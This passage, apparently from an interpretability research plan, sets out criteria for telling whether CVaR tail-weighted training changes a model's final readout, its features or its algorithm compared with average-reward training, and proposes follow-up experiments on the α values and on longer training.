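| Readout change | Training only the final layer of the average-reward models with CVaR matches the full CVaR models on the reserved failures, and the earlier layers differ by less than a margin set in advance |
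| Feature change | Training only the final layer falls short. A feature appears in all the CVaR models, passes latent scaling and can't be found in the others by a probe. Erasing it removes the CVaR models' advantage |
| Algorithm change | The models represent the same features, but $I$ differs between recipes by more than it does between reruns, and the difference predicts which reserved failures each model avoids |

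The most likely complication is a result between the first row and the last two, in which the same components produce the behavior in every model but have larger effects in the CVaR models. That would mean tail weighting had strengthened an existing circuit rather than building a new one. Comparing values of α would also help, because an effect of tail weighting should generally grow as α falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The effect should be absent from the models trained on a random twentieth of each batch.

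If the CVaR models had a new feature or algorithm, the researchers could continue training the average-reward models on the same data for several times as long. If those models developed the same mechanism, CVaR would only have made the model learn it sooner. If they still hadn't developed it after they stopped improving, that would be much stronger evidence that the objective determines which mechanism the model learns.
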